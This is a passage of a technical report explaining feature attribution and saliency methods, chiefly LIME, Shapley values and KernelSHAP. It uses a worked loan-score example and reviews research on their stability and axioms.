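# Feature attribution and saliency: two ways to explain a model's output by its inputs

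## What it means to explain one prediction by its inputs

Feature attribution and saliency are two families of methods for explaining a machine learning model's output by its inputs. Both give each part of the input a score, which people read as how much that part mattered. Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, change or remove parts of the input, record the resulting outputs, and fit a simple equation to the results. Saliency methods compute how steeply the output rises or falls as each part of the input changes, and often show the scores as a heatmap over an image.

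People usually explain a prediction to help someone decide whether to trust it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who sees this list can better judge whether to accept the prediction than one who sees only the word "flu".

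These methods treat a trained model as a function that takes in values and returns a number. Each value belongs to an input variable, also called a feature, which can be a column of a table, a word, a pixel, or a patch of neighbouring pixels that the analyst treats as one unit (a superpixel). Many models return several numbers at once, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object, so the analyst picks one to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is a list with one number for each input variable.

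These explanations are post hoc, meaning that the analyst produces them after training, without changing the model. They are also local, since each explains a single prediction, such as the one for a particular patient or image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes global methods as those that try to explain how features affect the output across a population. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

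### A loan score

A small invented model makes the rest easier to follow. A lender scores applicants on three input variables, namely savings, tenure (time in the current job) and income:

score = 4 × min(savings, 1) + 2 × tenure × income + income

The variables are in standardised units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The expression min(savings, 1) is the smaller of the applicant's savings and 1. The applicant whose score needs explaining has savings of 2, tenure of 1 and income of 1. Her score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The point of comparison is an applicant with 0 on all three variables, who scores 0.

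The formula is deliberately awkward in two ways. First, savings count only up to 1, so the second of our applicant's 2 units adds nothing to her score. Second, tenure appears only in a product with income, so it makes no difference for someone with an income of 0. Income also has a term of its own. The 2 points our applicant gets from the product would disappear if either her tenure or her income fell to 0, and there is no way to tell from the formula how to divide them between the two variables. An effect that depends on two or more variables jointly is called an interaction.

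A one-line formula needs no special method to explain it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that a simple model is its own best explanation and that only complex models need a simpler approximation. The loan score is still a useful example because anyone can check a method's output against the formula, which is rarely possible with a large neural network.

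### Sensitivity and contribution

"Which inputs mattered?" can mean two things. Applied to savings, it can mean how much the score would change if the applicant's savings changed slightly, which is the sensitivity of the score to savings. It can also mean how much of the score is due to her savings when she is compared with some other applicant, which is the contribution of savings.

The gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to each input variable. At a given input, it is a list of slopes, one for each variable, and each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that variable alone changes by a very small amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers. They took a steep slope to indicate a pixel where the smallest change would have the largest effect on the score of a class.

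A variable's contribution is measured against a reference input, also called a baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) base the need for a reference on how people assign blame. When we hold a cause responsible for something, we implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. A model generally cannot take an input with missing values, so the analyst has to choose values that represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the population average, examples drawn from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. The amount to divide among the variables is the model's output for the actual input minus its output for the reference. For the loan applicant, with the reference at (0, 0, 0), this is 7 − 0 = 7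 points.

The reference can be the model's estimate with no information about the input, rather than a single input. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a model that estimates a Titanic passenger's probability of survival. With no information about the passenger, the estimate is 32%. For one woman travelling third class, it is 67%. Her sex is the only fact that raised the estimate. Her third-class ticket lowered it, and her being an adult lowered it slightly. All three contributions are relative to the 32% estimate, and they would have to be different if the comparison were with, say, the other women on board.

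The two measures can rank the same variables in opposite order, even in a simple model. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person with two investments. Each dollar in the first becomes $1.05 after ten years, and each dollar in the second becomes $10. The person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000. The next dollar would earn more in the second investment, which has nearly ten times the return, but the first produced $105,000 of the total. So when a gradient heatmap and a list of contributions rank the inputs of one prediction differently, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may be measuring different things.

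*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, suggests that units make the distinction between sensitivity and contribution easy to remember. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, such as score points per dollar of savings, while a contribution is in units of output alone. If the lender started recording savings in cents, the sensitivity of the score to savings would fall to a hundredth of its old value, but the contribution of savings would stay the same. The study illustrates the distinction with the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When X₁ is π/2, the first term is at its maximum of 1, but its slope is 0.

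In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the variables with fixed weights, converting between the two is simple. The contribution is the slope multiplied by the difference between the variable's value and its reference value. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes this multiplication as the step that turns a sensitivity into an estimate of the change in output. For other models it is only an estimate, and it can be a bad one. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between the reference x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises by 1, and x is the only thing that changed. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the multiplication gives x a contribution of 0. The savings term of the loan score has the same shape, four times as high, and our applicant's savings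 fall on the flat part.

Ancona and colleagues think that people usually want an explanation to show contribution, and that sensitivity is for finding out how to change an input to get a different output. This seems right for a loan officer who has to justify the 7, since it would be odd to do so without mentioning savings, the largest term in the formula. But the applicant may well want to know how she could score higher, and for that she needs to know that saving more will not help. Even then, sensitivity is of limited use because it covers only small changes. If her savings fell from 2 to 1.5, the score would stay at 7, and if they fell to 0.5, it would drop to 5.

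Both measures describe the model, but they are easily taken to show more. A large contribution from tenure would mean that tenure raises the formula's output, not that people repay their loans because they have stayed in one job. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. They say that most of these methods compute associations relative to the chosen reference, and that reading them causally requires further assumptions, rarely stated by authors, about where the data came from.

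### What the names refer to

The literature has no settled terminology. Many authors call the whole field feature attribution, including Sarpong and Commey, whose survey covers methods based on Shapley values, on gradients and on masking, which means replacing the values of some variables to imitate their absence. Other authors call any heatmap over an image a saliency map, however it was computed. (In research on human vision, the phrase means a map of where people look first.) *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists seven names, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance". The chapter also includes LIME and SHAP, although it describes them as general feature attribution methods too.

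Molnar groups the methods by mechanism and by whether they use a reference, and the two groupings differ. The first separates LIME and SHAP, which manipulate parts of the input, from all methods that compute a gradient. The second puts LIME and SHAP together with Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, which adds up gradients along the path from the reference to the input, and separates all three from the plain gradient. The choice between masking and gradients is therefore separate from the choice between contribution and sensitivity.

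This report classifies methods by how they compute their scores. *Feature attribution* means a signed number for each input variable, meant to represent its impact on one output, and refers mainly to LIME and SHAP. *Saliency* means a score for each input variable taken from the gradient. Integrated Gradients therefore counts as a saliency method, even though it measures contribution. No rule would suit every paper, but this one lets readers classify a method from its procedure alone.

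"Local" and "global" have a second meaning that can confuse readers of the original papers. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes and global if it describes effects relative to a baseline, so both kinds of method explain a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* adopts their terms and notes that other work uses them differently. "Sensitivity" is more confusing because it has at least three meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the requirement that a variable get a nonzero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that variable and produce different outputs. The plain gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense but fails this requirement, as the flat function above shows. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* mentions another use, for how much an explanation changes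 when someone perturbs the input.

One more term needs a definition. The *structural model* is the simple equation that an attribution method fits to the behaviour of the real model. Ribeiro and colleagues allow it to be a decision tree or a list of rules, but in practice it nearly always has one term for each variable. Lundberg and Lee, who call it the explanation model, write it as a constant plus a sum. For the loan score it would be

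g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ stand for savings, tenure and income. Each z is a switch. It is 1 if the variable keeps the applicant's real value and 0 if the variable counts as absent. The coefficients φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the attributions, and φ₀ is the starting value when everything is absent. With all three switches at 1, the sum should come to the applicant's score of 7, or close to it. Papers also call this equation a surrogate model. It has nothing to do with the structural causal models of statistics, which represent how one thing in the world brings about another.

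### Origins

The oldest idea in feature attribution comes from economics, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn together. The result of this rule, the Shapley value, has since become a central solution concept in cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using it to explain single predictions, in 2010. They treated the input variables as the players, and used random sampling because the exact calculation runs through every subset of the variables. In the same year, Baehrens and colleagues published a gradient technique for Bayesian classifiers, and in 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to draw saliency maps for image networks. LIME followed in 2016. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which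 obtains Shapley values by fitting an equation much as LIME does. That year Sundararajan and colleagues also published Integrated Gradients, which they identify with a rule Aumann and Shapley worked out in 1974 for sharing the costs of a project.

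## The case for a fitted local equation: LIME

A model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near any one input, just as most curves look almost straight over a short enough stretch. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on this possibility. Ribeiro and colleagues fit a simple equation to the model's outputs around the input they want to explain.

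"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, requires an explanation to be simple enough for a person to take in, which rules out a list of hundreds of weights even if every weight is correct. It also requires local fidelity, meaning that the equation must match the model's behaviour near the input but not necessarily elsewhere. The method must use only the model's inputs and outputs, so that it works on any model, including kinds not yet invented. The paper treats gradients as a poor substitute, partly because the gradient is close to zero when a classifier is confident, which makes it hard to interpret.

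### The algorithm

An analyst using LIME first chooses the variables for the explanation, which can differ from the model's inputs. For example, a text classifier may take in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but the explanation can be about which words are present. Each chosen variable gets a switch, as in the structural model of the previous section.

LIME then creates masked copies of the input at random. In the 2016 version it draws a number, keeps that many variables, and masks the rest. It runs the model on every copy, records the output, and gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. The last step is to fit the equation to these weighted results. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as finding the equation g that minimises

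L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input whose output needs explaining.
- f is the model, and f(z) is its output for a masked copy z.
- z′ is the list of switches that describes the copy z.
- g is the structural model, which in the paper's experiments is a weighted sum of the switches.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy, equal to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance between x and z, and σ is the kernel width, which many papers call the bandwidth.
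- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The sum L runs over all the copies and measures how far the equation's outputs are from the model's, with errors near x counting most. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly with distance, so only the nearest copies matter. With a very large σ, all copies count about equally.

For text and images, LIME limits the equation to K variables by setting the penalty to zero if the equation uses at most K and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K variables exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates them. It selects K variables with lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the coefficients of those K variables by ordinary least squares.

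Nearly all of LIME's computing time goes to running the model being explained. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classification network, took about 10 minutes.

### Text, images and tables

For text, the variables are the words in the document. Masking a word means deleting it or replacing it with a neutral placeholder, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025).

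Single pixels mean little to a person, so for images the variables are superpixels, which are patches of similar colour found by a segmentation algorithm. LIME masks a patch by painting it a uniform colour such as grey, then shows the user the patches with the largest coefficients. In an example from the 2016 paper, Inception's top prediction for a photograph of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

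Tables need more preparation. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Explaining the Explainer*, the standard software divides the range of each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each column and then draws a value from that bin. The switch for a column is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise.

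The coefficient of savings then compares samples in the same quarter of the range as this applicant with all other samples. Our loan applicant has savings of 2, which is in the top quarter. If savings follow a normal distribution, that quarter starts at about 0.67, so every sample from the other quarters has too little savings to earn the full 4 points. Savings would therefore get a positive coefficient, even though the slope at 2 is zero.

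### The loan score

To keep the example simple, a masked variable takes a fixed reference value of 0. Three variables give only eight combinations, so we don't need random sampling or a length limit. The table lists the score for each combination and the values from two fitted equations.

| Variables kept | Score | Fit with equal weights | Fit to the nearest inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
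| savings | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| tenure | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| income | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| savings, tenure | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| savings, income | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| tenure, income | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| all three | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |

If all eight rows count equally, the best equation is

g = −0.5 + 4z₁ + 1z₂ + 2z₃

with the switches in the same order as before. It misses every score by half a point.

The other equation puts all the weight on the full applicant and the three inputs with one variable missing. Removing savings costs her 4 points, removing tenure costs 2, and removing income costs 3, so the equation is

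g = −2 + 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃

It matches those four scores exactly. Further away it is off by 2 points whenever tenure and income are both missing.

Changing only the closeness setting, with the same model, applicant and reference, raised the coefficient for tenure from 1 to 2 and for income from 2 to 3. Equal weights split the 2 points from the interaction evenly between tenure and income. The fit to the nearest inputs adds the full 2 points to each coefficient, and the intercept of −2 cancels the double counting. Savings kept its coefficient of 4 because its effect does not depend on the other two variables.

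A real kernel width gives something in between. If the squared distance is the number of masked variables and σ is 1, the full applicant has a weight of 1, and inputs with one, two and three variables missing have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The coefficients are then 4, 1.46 and 2.46. LIME's formula gives no reason to prefer one of these answers to another. (Lundberg and Lee later worked out the particular weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values.)

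### The experiments of 2016

The original tests used older models, such as support vector machines and random forests, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they are the evidence that first made LIME popular.

To test whether LIME finds the variables a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most 10 words per review, so they could read the important words directly from the model. On average, LIME's explanations contained more than 90% of those words, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure, which removed words one at a time, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. The test favoured LIME because the models used as few words as the explanations did. It also did not check whether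 LIME gave the words it found the right coefficients.

The next experiment tested whether explanations help people choose between models. The researchers trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words by hand, got only 88.6% of the held-out posts right. But on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, it got 69.0% right and the original got 57.3%, so people choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

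Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose which would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants, and most chose correctly. They did best with LIME explanations of examples selected for variety, but the simpler word-removal method also worked well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for explanations in general than for LIME in particular.

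In a follow-up, crowd workers deleted words that they thought a classifier should not use. Ten people each produced a new classifier in the first round, and after two more rounds there were 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and each classifier took about 11 minutes of work.

In the best-known test of LIME, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Some students might have thought of snow just because they were answering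 the same question a second time.

### Variation between runs

Because LIME samples at random, running it twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a setup that allows about 100 samples within a 20-second limit, and three runs of that size on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog highlighted noticeably different patches.

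Taking more samples reduces the variation between runs. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. The error shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many samples halve it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times, agreement between the runs was very low below about 200 samples and rose quickly after that. More computation can therefore remove most of this variation, although it can take a lot when the model is slow and there are many variables. An image with 50 superpixels, for example, has more than a quadrillion possible maskings.

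It also depends on the model and the input. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had rated high risk. They had no access to COMPAS, so they explained a random forest they had trained to imitate it. The same five variables came up consistently, including race, age and number of prior offences. For one newsgroup post about encryption, LIME chose the same three relevant words in every run. For another post it chose uninformative words, which Zhang and colleagues count as a further source of uncertainty. This seems too harsh on LIME, since the classifier really did use "Posting", another uninformative word.

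Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME, about 20 of which are meant to improve stability. DLIME replaces random sampling with clusters of training data, so repeated runs give the same explanation. S-LIME estimates how many samples are needed for a stable explanation. Others, such as GLIME, sample from a distribution that stays closer to the input.

BayLIME instead combines the samples with prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs or the output of another method. With a single variable and equal weights, the formula is

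coefficient = [λ / (λ + αwn)] × prior estimate + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × LIME's estimate

Here n is the number of samples, w is their weight, α is the precision of the data, and λ is the strength of the prior, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier observations. The prior is the same in every run, so a larger λ makes the explanations vary less between runs. Zhao and colleagues found that BayLIME without an informative prior was no more consistent than LIME. They also admit that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", though they regard this as a risk of all Bayesian methods. This is a reason for caution about stability scores in general, since a method that returned the same list for every input would have a perfect score.

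Recent work still finds large differences in stability. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a neural network that sorts scanned documents by type, changing only how LIME divided the page into patches. They measured the rank correlation between repeated runs, as well as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fitted equation reproduces.

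| How LIME divided the page | Rank correlation between runs | R² of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around blocks of text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Quickshift and SLIC are standard segmentation algorithms designed for photographs. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that patches should follow the structure of the document. With text boxes as patches, for instance, LIME showed the network's reliance on identification codes printed on the pages, which superpixels often obscured. But the number of patches probably matters too. The plain grid, with only 16 cells, was the most stable, and the finer the grid added to the text boxes, the less stable the results were.

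An energy study, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), compared the explanations from ten runs per prediction. They were very consistent for fault detection, but varied more when a neural network predicted energy use for buildings near the boundary between two building types.

### The choice of kernel width

Taking more samples does not remove LIME's dependence on the kernel width. The two equations for the loan score used no random sampling and still disagreed. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the effect can be much worse, even for a linear model. They applied LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ of ten variables, in which only the first two variables matter, and matter equally. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave the other eight coefficients close to 0, but the first two were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width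 of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to 0, so a variable as important as the first disappeared from the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

Their analysis also finds that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that variable, so a variable with no effect gets a coefficient of 0. However, the constant of proportionality differs between variables and depends on the width. Their proof measures distance slightly differently from the standard software, but a later analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), also finds that coefficients can change sign as the width changes. A user could therefore read the same variable as evidence for the prediction at one width and against it at another.

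*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width, which avoids the erratic range. For images, a large width also gives the coefficients a clear meaning, since according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a patch then gets a large coefficient if the model's output is much higher with the patch than without it. But the most reliable setting is also the least local, because a very large width gives all samples nearly the same weight, however far they are from the input. This conflicts with LIME's original argument that the model is simple only near the input.

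The distance over which LIME draws its samples raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues created synthetic data with eight variables and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, only three variables determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the variables that separate the regions and missed the three that determined the label. When they reduced the sampling range to a tenth for one of these points, LIME found the right three. The wider samples covered a larger neighbourhood, where the separating variables do change the output, so choosing those variables was not exactly wrong.

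A user with a real model does not know where such boundaries lie. OptiLIME, a repair covered in the survey by Knab and colleagues, searches for a width that balances stability against fit. BayLIME's priors also made explanations less sensitive to the width. But *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the width as hard to tune, particularly with many variables, and reports that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important variables in a model made of separate pieces.

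### Poor local fit

Even with plenty of samples and a sensible width, a weighted sum may not approximate the model well. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the equation's prediction at the explained input generally differs from the model's output, even when the model is linear. In the document study, the equations reproduced at best little more than half of the variation in the outputs, and about a fifth with SLIC superpixels.

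Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated this. They point out that a model may be far from linear even close to the input, and that no list of patches can explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible. They suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user, who can then disregard a poor explanation. This is sensible, but a good fit does not make the coefficients unique. For the loan score, the equation with equal weights has an R² of about 0.95, and the equation for the nearest inputs fits its four inputs perfectly. Either figure would reassure a user, but tenure is worth 1 point in the first equation and 2 in the second.

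Another remedy is a more flexible equation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a decision tree with soft boundaries and then adjust it by gradient descent to match the model's outputs near the input being explained. They report a consistently better fit on several tabular datasets, but the method requires more computation, and its branching rules are harder to take in than one number per variable.

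It is hard to tell which of the many repairs works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the variants they surveyed, and many of the papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME.

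## The case for averaging over all subsets: Shapley values and SHAP

The two LIME equations for the loan score differed on tenure because tenure adds 2 points if income already has its real value, and nothing otherwise. Shapley values account for this dependence on other variables by averaging each variable's effect over every order in which the variables could be set to their real values.

### Averaging over every order

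Three variables have six possible orders. For each order, the method starts from the reference score of 0, switches the variables to the applicant's real values one at a time, and credits each variable with the change in the score when it is switched.

| Order of arrival | Savings | Tenure | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings, tenure, income | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| savings, income, tenure | 4 | 2 | 1 |
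| tenure, savings, income | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| tenure, income, savings | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| income, savings, tenure | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| income, tenure, savings | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4** | **1** | **2** |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Each row adds up to 7, so the averages do too. The 2 points from the interaction always go to whichever of tenure and income comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 1 of those points on average.

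Going through the orders one by one soon becomes impractical, since ten variables have more than 3.6 million orders. But a variable's effect depends only on which variables arrived before it, not on the order they arrived in, so the same average can be written as a sum over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out variable i. d is the number of variables, and |S| is the number in S. The value function v gives the model's output when only the variables in S are known, which for the loan score means setting the others to 0. The second bracket is the change in output when variable i is added to S.

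The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. There are d! orders in total. The members of S can come first in |S|! different orders, and the variables after i can follow in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. For tenure, the empty subset has a weight of 1/3, savings alone and income alone have 1/6 each, and savings with income has 1/3. The value for tenure is

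(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/3 × 2) = 1

Because i is equally likely to arrive in any position, each subset size gets the same total weight. There are many more medium-sized subsets than very small or very large ones, so each medium-sized subset gets less weight.

### The four axioms

Averaging over orders looks like one reasonable choice among several. The main argument for it is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that seem hard to reject:

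- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the output with all variables known minus the output with none known. This is completeness under its older name.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** a variable that adds nothing to any subset gets 0. Many papers call this the dummy axiom.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

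The proof that only one rule satisfies all four is short. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains, any value function is a sum of simple ones called unanimity games, in which a certain group of variables produces a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The loan score is the sum of three such games: savings alone produces 4, income alone produces 1, and tenure and income together produce 2.

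The axioms fully determine the attributions in a game this simple. Variables outside the group get 0 by the null player axiom. Those inside get equal amounts by symmetry, and by efficiency these amounts add up to what the group produces. Tenure and income therefore get 1 point each from their joint game. Linearity then requires adding up the results of the three games, which gives 4 for savings, 1 for tenure and 1 + 1 = 2 for income.

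*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) works from three axioms and points out that any two of them also allow a division other than the Shapley value. So someone who doubts any one of the axioms has no reason to think that the Shapley value is the only acceptable answer.

Linearity is perhaps the least obvious of the four axioms, since it is about adding games together rather than fairness within one game. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that it is not needed. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player adds at least as much to every subset in one game as in another, the player's share in the first game is at least as large. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three conditions.

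### From games to explanations

Lundberg and Lee applied this result to a whole class of explanation methods under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the structural model from the first section:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

The methods differ only in how they choose the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties:

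- **Local accuracy:** with all the input's variables switched on, the equation gives the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a variable that was already absent from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before to every subset, its attribution does not fall.

Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models. For example, if the lender raised the reward for tenure × income from 2 points to 3, an explanation that gave tenure less credit than before would be inconsistent.

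They prove in their first theorem that, for a given way of representing absent variables, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Any other method of this form must therefore sometimes break local accuracy or consistency. LIME's equal-weight equation for the loan score breaks local accuracy, since it gives the applicant 6.5 instead of 7.

The theorem also needs symmetry, which Young's proof uses. Lundberg and Lee considered it redundant because they thought consistency implied it. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a counterexample that can be checked by hand. The counterexample is a rule that removes the variables in a fixed order and credits each one with the resulting drop in output. For the loan score, the order savings, tenure, income gives credits of 4, 2 and 1. If income is removed before tenure instead,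 income gets 3 and tenure gets 0.

This rule has all three properties. The credits add up to 7, absent variables get nothing, and a variable's credit depends only on what it adds to one particular subset, so the credit cannot fall when the variable adds more to every subset. But the rule can treat interchangeable variables differently. In van Batenburg's example, two variables are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, and the rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1. He also found that the formula printed in the 2017 paper has the wrong weights, so its values may not add up to the output. He proves that the Shapley values are the only solution once the formula is corrected and symmetry is restored as a fourth condition. The correction weakens the theorem, since a defender of SHAP must now argue for symmetry as well, but it doesn't change the values SHAP is meant to compute.

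### KernelSHAP

The second theorem of the 2017 paper connects Shapley values to LIME. LIME's designers chose its weights because they seemed sensible, and Lundberg and Lee found the ones that make the same kind of regression return the Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result for cooperative games in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee came across while preparing their paper. The method built on it, KernelSHAP, drops LIME's penalty for complexity and gives each subset S the weight

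weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty subset and for the full set, so both have infinite weight. In practice this means that the equation must match the model exactly in two places. The constant φ₀ must equal the output with nothing known, and φ₀ plus all the coefficients must equal the output for the real input.

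LIME's weights fall steadily as more variables are masked, whereas KernelSHAP gives a subset with one variable present the same weight as a subset with one variable missing. With ten variables, a subset of either kind has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has about 0.0014, 70 times less. The inputs closest to the applicant and those closest to the reference therefore count most. This makes KernelSHAP less local than LIME, because half of the weight goes to inputs that have little in common with the one being explained.

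The loan score has six subsets between the empty and the full one. Those with one variable have a weight of 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and those with two have 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3, so all six count equally. The two exact conditions are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 7, with the variables in the usual order of savings, tenure and income. Leaving out the common factor of 1/3, the quantity to minimise is

(φ₁ − 4)² + (φ₂ − 0)² + (φ₃ − 1)² + (φ₁ + φ₂ − 4)² + (φ₁ + φ₃ − 5)² + (φ₂ + φ₃ − 3)²

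Since the three coefficients add up to 7, φ₁ + φ₂ can be replaced by 7 − φ₃, and likewise for the other pairs. The expression becomes

2(φ₁ − 4)² + φ₂² + (φ₂ − 2)² + (φ₃ − 1)² + (φ₃ − 3)²

Each coefficient now appears separately. The best value is 4 for savings, 1 for tenure (halfway between 0 and 2), and 2 for income (halfway between 1 and 3). These values add up to 7 and match the averages over the six orders.

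The fitted equation only approximates the loan formula. It is exact for the applicant and the reference, but it is off by a full point on four of the other six scores. For example, it gives 1 point for tenure alone, which is worth nothing in the loan formula. LIME's equal-weight equation has a smaller squared error over the eight inputs because it does not have to be exact for the applicant or the reference.

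The coefficients of that LIME equation were also 4, 1 and 2. They match the Shapley values here because the loan score has no interaction among more than two variables, and equal weights and Shapley weights both split the effect of a pair evenly. If the lender added a bonus of 3 points that required all three variables, the Shapley values would each rise by 1, to (5, 2, 3), and add up to the new score of 10. The equal-weight coefficients would each rise by only 0.75, to (4.75, 1.75, 2.75).

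### Sampling and its error

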